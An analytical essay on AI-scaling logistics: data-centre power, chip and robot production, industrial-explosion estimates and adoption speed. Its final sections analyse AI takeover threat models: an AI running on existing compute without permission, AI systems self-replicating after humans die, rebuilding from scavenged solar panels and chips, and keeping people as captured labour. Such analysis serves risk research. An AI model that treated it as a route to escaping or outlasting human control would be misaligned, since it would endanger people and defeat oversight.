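Epoch AI's 2024 study is an early logistics feasibility analysis of AI. It examined whether the largest training runs, which had been growing about fourfold a year, could keep growing at that rate until 2030, when the largest would take 2 × 10^29 calculations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training. The study compared this requirement with the likely supply of power, chips and training data, and accounted for the delays that arise when chips exchange results.

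The power calculation started from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had trained on 16,000 chips. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling, that took 27 MW. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. But the authors expected chips to be four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the energy, and training to last three times as long:

5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200 times the power, or about 6 GW

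They expected AI data centres in the United States to grow from 3 GW to about 30 GW. The best-supplied company might have a third of that and put 80% of its share, or about 8 GW, into one training run. That would be enough if the company spread the run over several sites. A single 5 GW campus, the largest they expected, could also power the run if training lasted more than 300 days. Chips looked less scarce. The run needed the equivalent of nearly 20 million H100s, and they estimated that 20 million to 400 million would be available for training. They concluded that power would probably run short first and chips second.

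So far, construction has gone faster than the study's central estimate. Growth from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030 would mean about 9.5 GW by the end of 2026. By November 2026, the 96 sites that Epoch tracks, most of them American, had 15.1 GW of capacity for computers alone. The study projected campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and one has already passed 1 GW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, lists Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2, which was the largest in September at 946 MW.

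The record may not keep rising at this rate. It has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and at that pace it would reach about 3.5 GW by the spring of 2028. The largest site that Epoch expects by then, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 GW. But Epoch leaves out projects that have not yet broken ground, and builders have sometimes finished very quickly, as with the first Colossus site, which took 122 days.

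The study's prediction that power would run short before chips is harder to judge, because memory has limited the number of chips worldwide since 2025, while power and permits have delayed particular sites. The study correctly named memory and packaging as the main constraints on chip production.

Epoch's 2025 essay on lead times was more pessimistic. It estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute would add about a year to the time it takes to get more. Investors would want to see results before paying for the next step, so a trillion-dollar cluster expected around 2030 on trend would slip to around 2035. There is little sign of this slowdown yet. OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year when the essay came out, and by November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that annual compute spending was growing threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. The essay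 forecast Meta's Hyperion data centre for late 2029 or 2030, and Epoch now expects it in 2028. But the longest delays in the essay apply to projects much bigger than any of these, so it could still be right.

The total computing power of the chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will use a rising share of the world's chips and leave a smaller share to run AI workers.

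### Can spending clear the shortages?

The history of chip packaging suggests that supply can expand quickly. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites an industry forecast that the remaining gap between supply and demand would shrink from 20% to 10% during 2026. Memory customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

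Better software and chip design help too. In the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold by Epoch's measure, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. In the gigawatt example, a similar gain in efficiency would raise the number of workers without using more electricity.

Developers have also found ways to get power without waiting for the grid. SpaceXAI, which owns Colossus 2, installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, and Anthropic is reportedly spending $3.4 billion on turbines for its own sites. They are spending more to avoid a long wait, as the Allies did with the Red Ball Express in 1944.

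Off-grid power works less well if everyone turns to it. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* finds that it depends on much of the same scarce equipment as grid power, so a company that avoids the wait for a grid connection may have to wait for generators instead. In RAND's illustrative scenarios, disruptions to the supply of key components would cut the grid capacity available in 2030 by 7% to 31%.

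Local opposition is also hard to overcome with money. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that opposition and shortages of skilled workers and equipment threaten even projects backed by large technology companies. In New Mexico, regulators blocked a gas pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter, and the company issued a legal notice to protect itself if the project is late or never built. The Week's *Data centers*, which describes the case, also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that developers may complete only half of their planned capacity in the near term. If chips keep arriving on time, some could sit waiting for a building with power, much as loaded trains waited on the Belgian railways in 1944.

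The queue for grid connections is a poor measure of the shortage. American developers have asked for 1,066 GW, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to only about 28% of it. TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?* explains that many developers file the same project with several utilities to see which can connect it first, while others are speculating on land. When the utility company Exelon began to demand financial guarantees, the data-centre demand it considered highly probable fell from 18 GW to about 11 GW. Even so, 28% of the requests is about 300 GW, far more than the middle case needs for a billion AI workers, though a commitment does not guarantee that utilities will deliver the power on time.

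These delays apply to new capacity, which an AI system acting without permission might not need because it could run on compute that its developer or others already supply.

### Will employers be slower than the hardware?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI methods can improve quickly, but that deployment is limited mainly by the time companies need to build useful products and the time people and organisations need to change how they work. They give the example of factories, which took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. If AI spreads in the same way, organisations will adopt it more slowly than the supply of chips and power would allow.

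If that were already the case, we would expect idle chips and falling prices for the best models. Epoch AI found roughly the opposite in May 2026. By its rough measures, demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them was growing 3.4-fold. Anthropic had cut some users' peak-hour quotas and was encouraging them to work at other times.

But token counts overstate how far organisations have changed. Google is probably the largest producer of tokens, mainly because it puts AI summaries into its search results, which doesn't require any employer to reorganise. Much of the heaviest use at work is in software. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a single month, and some of Apple's engineers can reportedly spend $300 a day on tokens.

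Software engineering is a small occupation, with about 30 million people worldwide, and a 2025 survey found that about 47% of developers used AI daily. Epoch calculates that if all the daily users used it as intensively as the staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. On long requests, the 48,000 racks in the gigawatt example could supply 500 million tokens a second. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't fit software very well, because programmers can adopt AI faster than the industry can supply it.

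There is less evidence about other jobs. A 2026 survey of more than 2,000 Americans, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, found that half of employed people who use AI now use it for work. That is quick for such a new technology, but an employee who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts the same as one whose department has reorganised around AI agents. The survey is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that deep changes take much longer than first use.

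The two limits also affect each other. Epoch expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models, so that companies keep them for their most valuable work, such as programming, and everyone else moves to smaller ones. The higher prices would give an insurer or a hospital that is still deciding whether to reorganise around AI another reason to wait.

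## How fast could AI-run factories and robots multiply?

AI can do office work with only chips and electricity, but digging ore, pouring concrete and assembling machines also take physical labour, whether by people or robots. Some researchers expect an industrial explosion, in which AI-directed labour, and later robots, build more productive capacity and physical production grows faster and faster. Its pace depends on the doubling time, which is how long a set of robots and factories takes to build a second set. The number of robots in the world last doubled in about six years. These researchers think that robots building robots could double their number in about a year at first, and then speed up.

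### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its authors call rough, begins with people doing manual work under the direction of AI. Each worker would carry a phone whose camera and microphone let the AI follow the job and give advice. The AI would also plan the work of whole factories and building sites. The note puts the gain in output at about tenfold:

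2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) ≈ 10

These numbers come mostly from existing differences between workers and between firms. A firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker, and the best firms produce about three times as much as the average firm. The last factor is based on the assumption that office workers who lose their jobs to AI move into manual ones. The gain happens only once, and *The industrial explosion*, a June 2025 version of the note, predicts it will come within a few years.

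A tenfold increase in output is probably too much to expect from labour alone. The best firms are ahead partly because they have better machines, which advice can't supply, and making ten times as many cars would take close to ten times as much steel. A comment on *The industrial explosion* quotes the opposite criticism from David Manheim, who thought the best workers might be many times better than the average.

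In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers. No single robot has to copy itself. A whole set of factories makes parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until together they can reproduce the set. Forethought estimates the first doubling in two ways, starting with what existing factories produce:

doubling time = value of factories and equipment ÷ value they add in a year

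In 2022 American manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value, so on this measure they could reproduce that capital in about two years. Forethought then assumes that AI management would make them two to four times as productive, which cuts the doubling time to a year or less. The comparison is generous, because much of what factories make is food, medicine and fuel, and because the $5.4 trillion leaves out the mines, power stations and railways they depend on.

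The other estimate is based on how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to one or two years because building new factories quickly costs far more than renting space in old ones. It then shortens the estimate to about one year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. At the end of the appendix with these calculations, however, Forethought expects a doubling time of "a few years", which seems safer.

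Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Judging by how costs have fallen in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the doubling time halves.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger things. Small objects are quicker to make, and animals give a rough idea of the possible speed. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought uses days or weeks as the limit on doubling time. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses the case for a doubling every week. The animals are evidence that something can copy itself that fast, but they can't make chips or turbines. No one has built even one part of the diamond machines described in AI takeover scenarios.

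### Thirteen doublings to a billion

By Forethought's count, manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. Going from 100,000 to a billion is a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13.3 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time from 100,000 robots to a billion |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 year, halving after every three doublings | 5.7 years |
| 1 year, halving after every five doublings | 8.3 years |
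| 1 year | 13.3 years |
| 2 years | 26.6 years |

Wear lengthens these times only modestly, because most of the robots in a fast-growing population are new. If each robot lasted three years, a doubling time of one year would lengthen to about 15 months.

The table also shows that some sceptics and enthusiasts expect similar growth at first. In the Asterisk interview, the journalist Timothy B. Lee expected it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Starting from 100,000 robots, that means doubling every nine months to two years, about the same as Forethought's initial pace. Lee and Forethought disagree about whether growth would then accelerate, and Lee also thinks that today's humanoids are nowhere near a working prototype.

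### What factories make now

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate world production in 2025 and how fast it has been growing.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

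The trend for humanoid robots is the fastest and the least reliable. It starts from a few hundred machines, and most buyers want them for research or publicity because the robots can't yet do much useful work. Bank of America projected 90,000 humanoids for 2026 and 1.2 million for 2030 (reported in Fortune, 2026), which means doubling every 13 months.

Factory robots are mainly robotic arms. About 4.7 million industrial robots were in use in 2024, or 177 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, according to The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived*. Deloitte predicted that the total would pass 5 million in 2025 and could reach 5.5 million in 2026. If it kept growing at that 2024–2026 rate, it would double in about nine years.

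Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, so a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière calculate how many humanoids the world's current supply could equip if nobody else used any:

- planetary reducers, for joints such as the thighs: 500,000 a year
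- cycloidal reducers, common in elbows: 500,000
- strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers: 1 million
- torque sensors and high-resolution encoders: 1.25 million
- planetary roller screws: 1.5 million
- servo motors: about 4.5 million

Raw materials would run short later. A commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up*, an online estimate of robot production, passed on a suggestion that batteries for a billion robots a year would take ten times current world lithium output. Denain and Rivière's list doesn't cover ores and metals, so there is less evidence about these limits than about reducers.

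### When one part grows slowly

Suppose every robot needs one irreplaceable part whose production doubles only every two years. If robot makers already use the entire supply, reaching a billion robots takes about 27 years. Doubling the rest of the factory every three months instead of every year wouldn't shorten that time, because unfinished robots would pile up waiting for the part.

Spare supply at the start would shorten the wait. Reducer makers could equip about 31 times as many humanoids as were built in 2025 if the makers of industrial arms and machine tools got none. If the irreplaceable part started with the same margin, its supply would have to grow about 320-fold instead of 10,000-fold, which would take 8.3 doublings, or just under 17 years.

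A redesign that halves the number of parts per robot saves one doubling, which takes two years in this example. Robots could also come to need more parts. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think that similar hands across the industry could triple the demand for reducers, or more than triple it. Tripling it would add three years. Better software may make such hands unnecessary for many jobs, since the company Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers.

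A substitute can remove the limit, but building up its production takes time. After Japan captured the rubber plantations of South-East Asia in 1942, the United States had to make synthetic rubber on a large scale. Even with huge government spending, building the industry from almost nothing took four years.

Stockpiles of parts help least because rapid growth quickly uses them up. When output doubles every year, each year's robots need about as many parts as all earlier robots combined, so a reserve equal to all the parts the industry has ever used lasts about a year.

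On current plans, reducer capacity would double by 2028 and double again by 2030, about as slowly as capacity for the invented part. Denain and Rivière think a sudden surge in demand could instead multiply it by 10 to 30, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Unlike chips, reducers don't need clean rooms, and Chinese firms are already investing heavily in reducers.

### A million robots a month

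*AI 2027* describes much faster growth. In its "race" ending, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028 and waive most regulations inside them. A superintelligence directs human builders through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month. On its own, this robot economy would double in about a year, but it grows faster because it can buy what it needs from the human economy.

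In the scenario's notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland support the one-year figure by comparing a car factory's weight with its output. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes 750,000 cars a year, which weigh about 1.5 million tons. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate from the weight of the Empire State Building that the plant weighs well under a million tons, so it produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But the plant assembles steel, glass and batteries made in other factories. Including the steelworks, parts makers and mines would lengthen the time considerably, and cars are easier to make, ton for ton, than precision machine tools.

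*AI 2027*'s million robots a month is 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière imagine a surge in demand at the end of 2027, with ordinary human managers in charge. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. *AI 2027* has a higher figure two years earlier, but its robots needn't be humanoids. Notes to the scenario's other ending count all the new kinds of robot together and describe many of them as fixed machines. By the loosest definition, the world already makes about 4 million robots a month, nearly all of them vacuum cleaners and drones, so the forecast is hard to test without knowing what work the robots can do.

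Factory buildings look like a smaller problem than parts. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

### Ford's bomber plant

*AI 2027* explains the zones' fast growth by comparison with the Second World War, when every American carmaker turned its workers and facilities over to military production (The Henry Ford, *B-24 Bomber in Flight, Willow Run Bomber Plant, 1944*). The scenario assumes a similar conversion about five times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this a reasonable guess and admit that it is faster than any conversion in history.

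The best-known wartime example is Willow Run in Michigan, where Ford built B-24 bombers. The dates come from the Ann Arbor District Library, The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame*, Don Sherman's history of the plant and The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*.

| Event | Date | Months after the order |
|---|---|---|
| First contract, for parts of the aircraft | March 1941 | 0 |
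| Construction begins | April 1941 | 1 |
| First complete bomber | June to August 1942 (accounts differ) | 15–17 |
| 31 bombers in a month | January 1943 | 22 |
| 190 bombers in a month | June 1943 | 27 |
| One bomber every 63 minutes | March 1944 | 36 |

Ford built the Willow Run plant on bare farmland rather than converting an existing factory, according to Mac's Motor City Garage. Consolidated had already designed the bomber and was building it. Ford brought engineers and experience of mass production, but it needed new tools and a new workforce. Nine hundred people worked day and night to design the tooling, which included more than 30,000 dies for stamping metal, as many as eight or nine car model changes would require. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* describes on-site classrooms where new workers learned to rivet. The army also changed the bomber's design eight times between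 September 1940 and December 1941, and any change made once the line was running required more retooling.

A true conversion can be quicker. Ford refitted a plant in Louisville for electric vehicles in eight to ten months, and Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Tesla also plans to make Optimus robots in the part of its Fremont factory that built the Model S and Model X, according to The American Spectator's *The Robot Revolution Is Nigh*. The long-term goal is a million robots a year, so the production rate in *AI 2027* would require the equivalent of twelve such projects at full output.

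At five times the speed of Willow Run, a factory would reach full output about seven months after the order, which roughly matches the scenario's timetable. Kokotajlo and Lifland reason that superintelligences could guide every worker by phone while tracking every supplier. That would certainly help with planning and training. But if design, planning and correcting mistakes took half of Ford's 36 months, and AI cut that time to nothing, the other 18 months of pouring concrete, cutting dies and assembling aircraft would still have to go two and a half times as fast.

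National figures support the scenario better. American production of fighter aircraft grew 2.8-fold a year during the war and tank production about 4.5-fold, so they doubled roughly every eight and six months. There is therefore ample precedent for doubling output of a single product in a year. The car industry could expand military production this fast because it stopped making cars and took steel, machine tools and workers that others had been using. An economy can't double everything at once in that way, so converting existing industry explains a fast start better than it explains continued growth.

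*How quickly could robots scale up* estimates that converted car factories could make a billion robots a year in under five years, without help from robots. A commenter got a similar result by assuming that output would start at 10,000 a year and grow tenfold annually. But by his own rough figures, combat aircraft production rose tenfold in the first year or two and then only doubled each year. At that pace, reaching a billion robots a year would take about 15 years.

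### Would robots remove the shortage of workers?

Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) answers Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who imagined robot factories quickly covering the Nevada desert. The essay argues that making more of any advanced machine requires making more of all its components. The factories would need ore mined by robots, and the factories would have to build those robots. Officials also have to approve plans. CERN, the European physics laboratory, spent $20 million and several years just on planning its next collider. AI also lacks tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down. The essay predicts that the robot revolution will take "decades at best".

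The circle of robots, ore and factories is less of an obstacle than it appears, because steelworks have always needed steel. Economists can calculate how fast such a circle grows. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, does so with the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He replaces human workers with robots and chips and looks for the fastest growth rate at which, for every product,

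output ≥ what all industries use up + what they need in order to expand

AI-run factories and robots could double about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive barely changes the doubling time, because they are a small part of the total cost. If half the output went to people instead of new factories, the doubling time would be 20 months.

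According to Binder, past growth was slow because nobody could manufacture workers. A second factory is of little use without a second workforce, so the United States consumes about four fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. With robots for workers, it could reinvest far more.

This is a good reply to anyone who just extrapolates past growth, but scarce labour can't fully explain why that growth was slow. Poor countries with plenty of underemployed workers have also had to build factories, and *AI 2027* notes that even the fastest of them, such as China, took most of a decade to double their economies. Binder could answer that these countries lacked experienced engineers and managers, and that AI would fill those roles. That answer depends on AI having the tacit knowledge that the Nautilus essay says it lacks.

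In the 1980s General Motors tried to run a factory in Saginaw, Michigan, without people. Its robots, which could neither see nor reason, confused car models and could not fit bumpers, and the company eventually closed the factory. By 2026 AI-controlled robots could fold laundry and put cardboard boxes together. This is progress, but it is still far from keeping a steelworks running. Binder writes that current AI isn't close to doing everything people can, and his calculation starts only from the point when it can.

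He also expects a slow start, because today's economy has few of the machine tools that make robots. In his model, total output takes several years to double the first time. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in two. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, which is close to Denain and Rivière's upper range.

Binder points out that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would hardly slow growth. But lead times matter too. An economy that doubles every year needs twice as much ore each year as the year before, and a cheap mine that opens late can hold up an expensive factory. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect superintelligences to find new deposits and mine the seabed before existing mines run short, which assumes that another new industry will be ready on time. Binder accepts that oil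 would run out and that replacing fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

He thinks permits would delay an explosion but not prevent it, because a state that refused robot factories would see its neighbours grow rich from them. That seems right over decades, but it gives less support to a forecast like *AI 2027*, where a dispute that closed the zones for a year would set growth back by a whole doubling.

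Some jobs may also be hard to automate. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because displaced workers could move to the remaining tasks. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. He expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. If it hadn't, growth would again depend on how many people were available and how quickly they could train.

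## Could AI systems keep running without human labour?

Estimates of how fast robot factories could multiply assume that people will do whatever the robots can't. An AI system that killed those people, or caused a collapse in which they stopped going to work, would lose the staff of the power stations, mines and chip factories that keep it running. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would still reduce its output to zero. Tractors greatly increase harvests, for example, but they would sit idle without people. She uses the term "adequacy" for the point at which machines could first produce something in a sector by themselves, however slowly.

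Self-sufficient AI means AI systems that, together with their power plants, mines, factories and robots, can keep running without human labour. Cotra proposed the idea in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, with the test of whether the AI systems could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. As well as repairing the grid and the data centres, robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new power stations to run them.

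The test also depends on what people have let AI do. A system might be able to run a power station and still fail because human crews run all of them. Cotra thinks this gap between ability and use would last no more than a couple of years, since AI companies and their suppliers would rush to automate their own work.

### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra debated the forecast with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Asterisk. She thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee put the chance within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

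Lee has reported on robots that seemed ready and then spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunch around a university campus at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company is far bigger now, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human upkeep and thin profit margins have slowed their spread. He also points to Waymo, whose self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago. It turned out to be very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take.

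Cotra, by contrast, thinks weak software held back self-driving cars more than hardware did, and that the same is probably true of humanoid robots. If so, better AI could make existing robot designs useful quite suddenly.

Lee replied that the robots' bodies are poor too. Robots can dance, but they have trouble picking things up without crushing them, because their hands lack the human hand's many touch sensors and fine control. They also wear out. He imagined a million-dollar prototype that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Repairs matter more in this scenario than in ordinary business, because an AI system without people cannot send a broken robot back to the factory as an employer can.

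They also disagreed about tacit knowledge. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replied that companies will train AI systems on that knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems may learn an unfamiliar job as people do, by reading, doing it badly at first and improving by trial and error.

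The profit argument is convincing for TSMC, which can't make AI chips as fast as customers want them. The interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that it is weaker for the thousands of obscure suppliers further up the chain. Self-sufficiency requires all of them, and Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill the gaps. Her forecast therefore depends mostly on AI systems that learn new physical jobs quickly. She expects automated AI research to produce such systems, and thinks it could overtake human researchers within about five years.

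Both named evidence that would change their minds. Cotra wants to see robot hands improve, humanoid production grow and general-purpose robot software get noticeably better within two or three years. If the software stagnated, she would lengthen her forecast for the robot route. She would also like someone to map all of AI production, record which tasks people still do, and repeat this over time.

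Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots. If the number of cheap, reliable ones rose quickly, he would move his forecast earlier even if their hands were bad, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. But if robotics advanced quickly and factories still bought few humanoids, he would conclude that specialised machines were doing 95% to 99% of each job and people remained essential for the rest. Cotra would count that automation as progress towards self-sufficiency. The recent growth in humanoid production doesn't yet meet Lee's standard, because few of the robots do useful work.

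### Starting from one solar panel

An AI system might not need a chip industry straight away if it could use the equipment people left behind. The two people who argued online about whether a superintelligence could make logistics trivial also disagreed about this. One claimed that robots and solar-powered chips would stop working within weeks or months without modern industry. The other replied with a story in which everyone dies at once, leaving an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots search nearby houses for more chips and panels, and each chip they connect to a panel runs another copy of the AI. They build more robots from scavenged parts and eventually break into data centres that hold hundreds of millions more chips.

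He thought that little of this equipment would break soon. Solar cells can work for 30 years, and chips reportedly last for decades. The first robots could be crude, since students have built fingerless $20,000 robots that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under remote control.

New chips would come later, from a simpler industry than today's. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which requires very complicated machines. Electron beams can draw finer patterns with equipment that is much easier to build, but they are too slow to compete commercially. An AI system with no competitors could make up for the low speed by filling square kilometres of warehouse with these machines.

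His opponent answered that the generators supplying the AI would break down within weeks or months. He expected power grids to collapse within days and the AI to lose all electricity within two weeks. He also thought the first dangerous systems would need far more than one chip each. He expected rebuilding to take at least centuries because the AI would have so little computing power and few easily accessible resources.

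He had overlooked that the solar panel in the story was not connected to the grid. Once he realised this, he accepted that the AI could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully. His argument for weeks or months therefore depended mainly on the grid.

They still disagreed about how much computing power one AI needs, which greatly affects how much electricity it uses. Suppose a 400-watt solar panel produces 1.6 kWh a day, from the equivalent of four hours of full sun. A home computer's graphics chip that draws 300 watts around the clock uses 7.2 kWh a day, so it needs five panels and a battery. A 140 kW rack of 72 AI chips needs 2,100 panels. Two clumsy robots could probably collect five panels from a street of houses, but 2,100 would be a large construction project.

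### How long would the chips last?

If nobody makes new chips and a constant share fails each year, the surviving part of the fleet is easy to calculate:

share still working = (1 − annual loss)^years

A fleet that loses 9% a year halves in about 7 years, and one that loses 2% a year halves in about 34. The right rate is hard to find because most published figures come from companies that were training AI models and recorded whatever interrupted the training.

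The 9% comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. In 54 days, faults in the chips caused 148 unexpected interruptions and faults in their memory caused another 72. TrendForce reports the resulting estimate:

220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9% a year

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives a rate almost twice as high, one failure per 50,000 hours of running, or 17.5% a year. That matches the rate for all 419 unexpected interruptions in Meta's run, including those caused by software bugs and network faults, so it overstates how often the chips themselves fail.

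Even 9% is probably too high, because a chip that interrupts a training run isn't necessarily dead. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, cites one study in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and another, of 256 chips, in which it resolved 73%. If those shares applied to Meta's chip faults, between 2.4% and 7% of the chips would be lost each year.

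Newer chips may also fail less often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a later run at Meta on about 32,000 chips, with 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Memory and computing faults in the chips caused about 30% of these interruptions. With eight chips to a server, that is a fault rate of about 3.2% per chip per year.

The longest record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analysed 19,319 of its chips and found that 4,220 had one of two serious faults within nearly seven years. That is about 3.5% a year if all the chips were in use the whole time, but many probably weren't, so the true rate was probably higher. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports a much higher rate in IBM's AI clusters, where IBM found that 2% to 5% of hardware failed every month. Many of those failures needed repair by the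 vendor.

| Evidence | Loss per year | Half the fleet gone after |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, 5% a month | 46% | 1.1 years |
| IBM, 2% a month | 22% | 2.9 years |
| Meta's Llama 3 run, every chip fault counted as a loss | 9% | 7 years |
| Titan | At least 3.5% | 20 years at most |
| Meta's later run | 3.2% | 21 years |
| Llama 3 run, if restarting cured 73% of faults | 2.4% | 28 years |

Apart from the IBM figures, which cover more than chips, these rates support the case for a small start. A small AI population would also cope with them better than a large one. A fleet of 10 million chips that halves every seven years falls to about 10,000 after 70 years. That decline would ruin an AI civilisation with a billion workers, but the remaining chips might be plenty for a small one slowly building its first chip factory.

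The calculation could be wrong in either direction. Electronics tend to fail faster as they age, and none of these records runs beyond seven years. A good chip can also become unusable when a minor part fails. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) traces Titan's two main faults to failing resistors on the circuit boards. But Titan's chips lasted longer in the lower part of each cabinet than at the top, and earlier research had linked their reliability to heat. An AI system that ran its chips slowly and cool might therefore lose fewer than Meta, which runs them hard.

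### What would fail first?

The grid would almost certainly fail before the chips. The two-week estimate is weak evidence, since it rests on a couple of Reddit comments, one from a forum about surviving zombies. But it is probably about right for a grid that depends on gas and coal deliveries and on crews who clear fallen trees from the lines. Parts of the grid might last longer, because an AI could take over the control rooms, and dams and solar farms need no fuel. In Understanding AI, Lee wrote that few robots, if any, had the dexterity to fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers.

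Data centres themselves need less human attention than one might expect. The 54-day Llama 3 run required only three significant interventions by Meta's staff, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*, and automatic systems handled everything else. But software can only restart a job or move it to a healthy machine, so people still have to repair the broken machines before the spares run out.

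For an AI system with its own solar panels, the robots would probably fail first. Few humanoids have worked in ordinary jobs for long enough to have a reliable service record, so Lee's guesses are about the best available. One of his examples is a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. A fleet of these could in principle mend itself:

share of working time spent on repairs = robot-days per repair ÷ days between breakdowns

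If each repair takes another robot two days, the fleet spends two sevenths of its time on repairs. If each repair takes seven days, the robots do nothing but repair each other, much as a mule on a long enough journey eats everything it carries. Each robot would also need a new motor every week. Scavenged parts might last for some time, but making precision motors takes a factory, which also needs robots.

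A data centre left without people would probably shut down within weeks, but a few copies of an AI could probably run for decades on scavenged solar panels. Whether those copies could do anything useful in that time would depend on whether their robots could make spare parts before the existing supply ran out.

### Labour as a captured supply

An AI system that keeps people working for it doesn't need to be self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, though nobody has counted them. In the Asterisk debate, she asked how far that number could fall if AI directed workers through cameras and earpieces while millions of robots did most of the physical work. She thought a few thousand people might be enough. Lee thought the total would still be in the tens of millions, because the jobs are scattered. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, someone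 has to be there to do the 1% of the work the robots can't.

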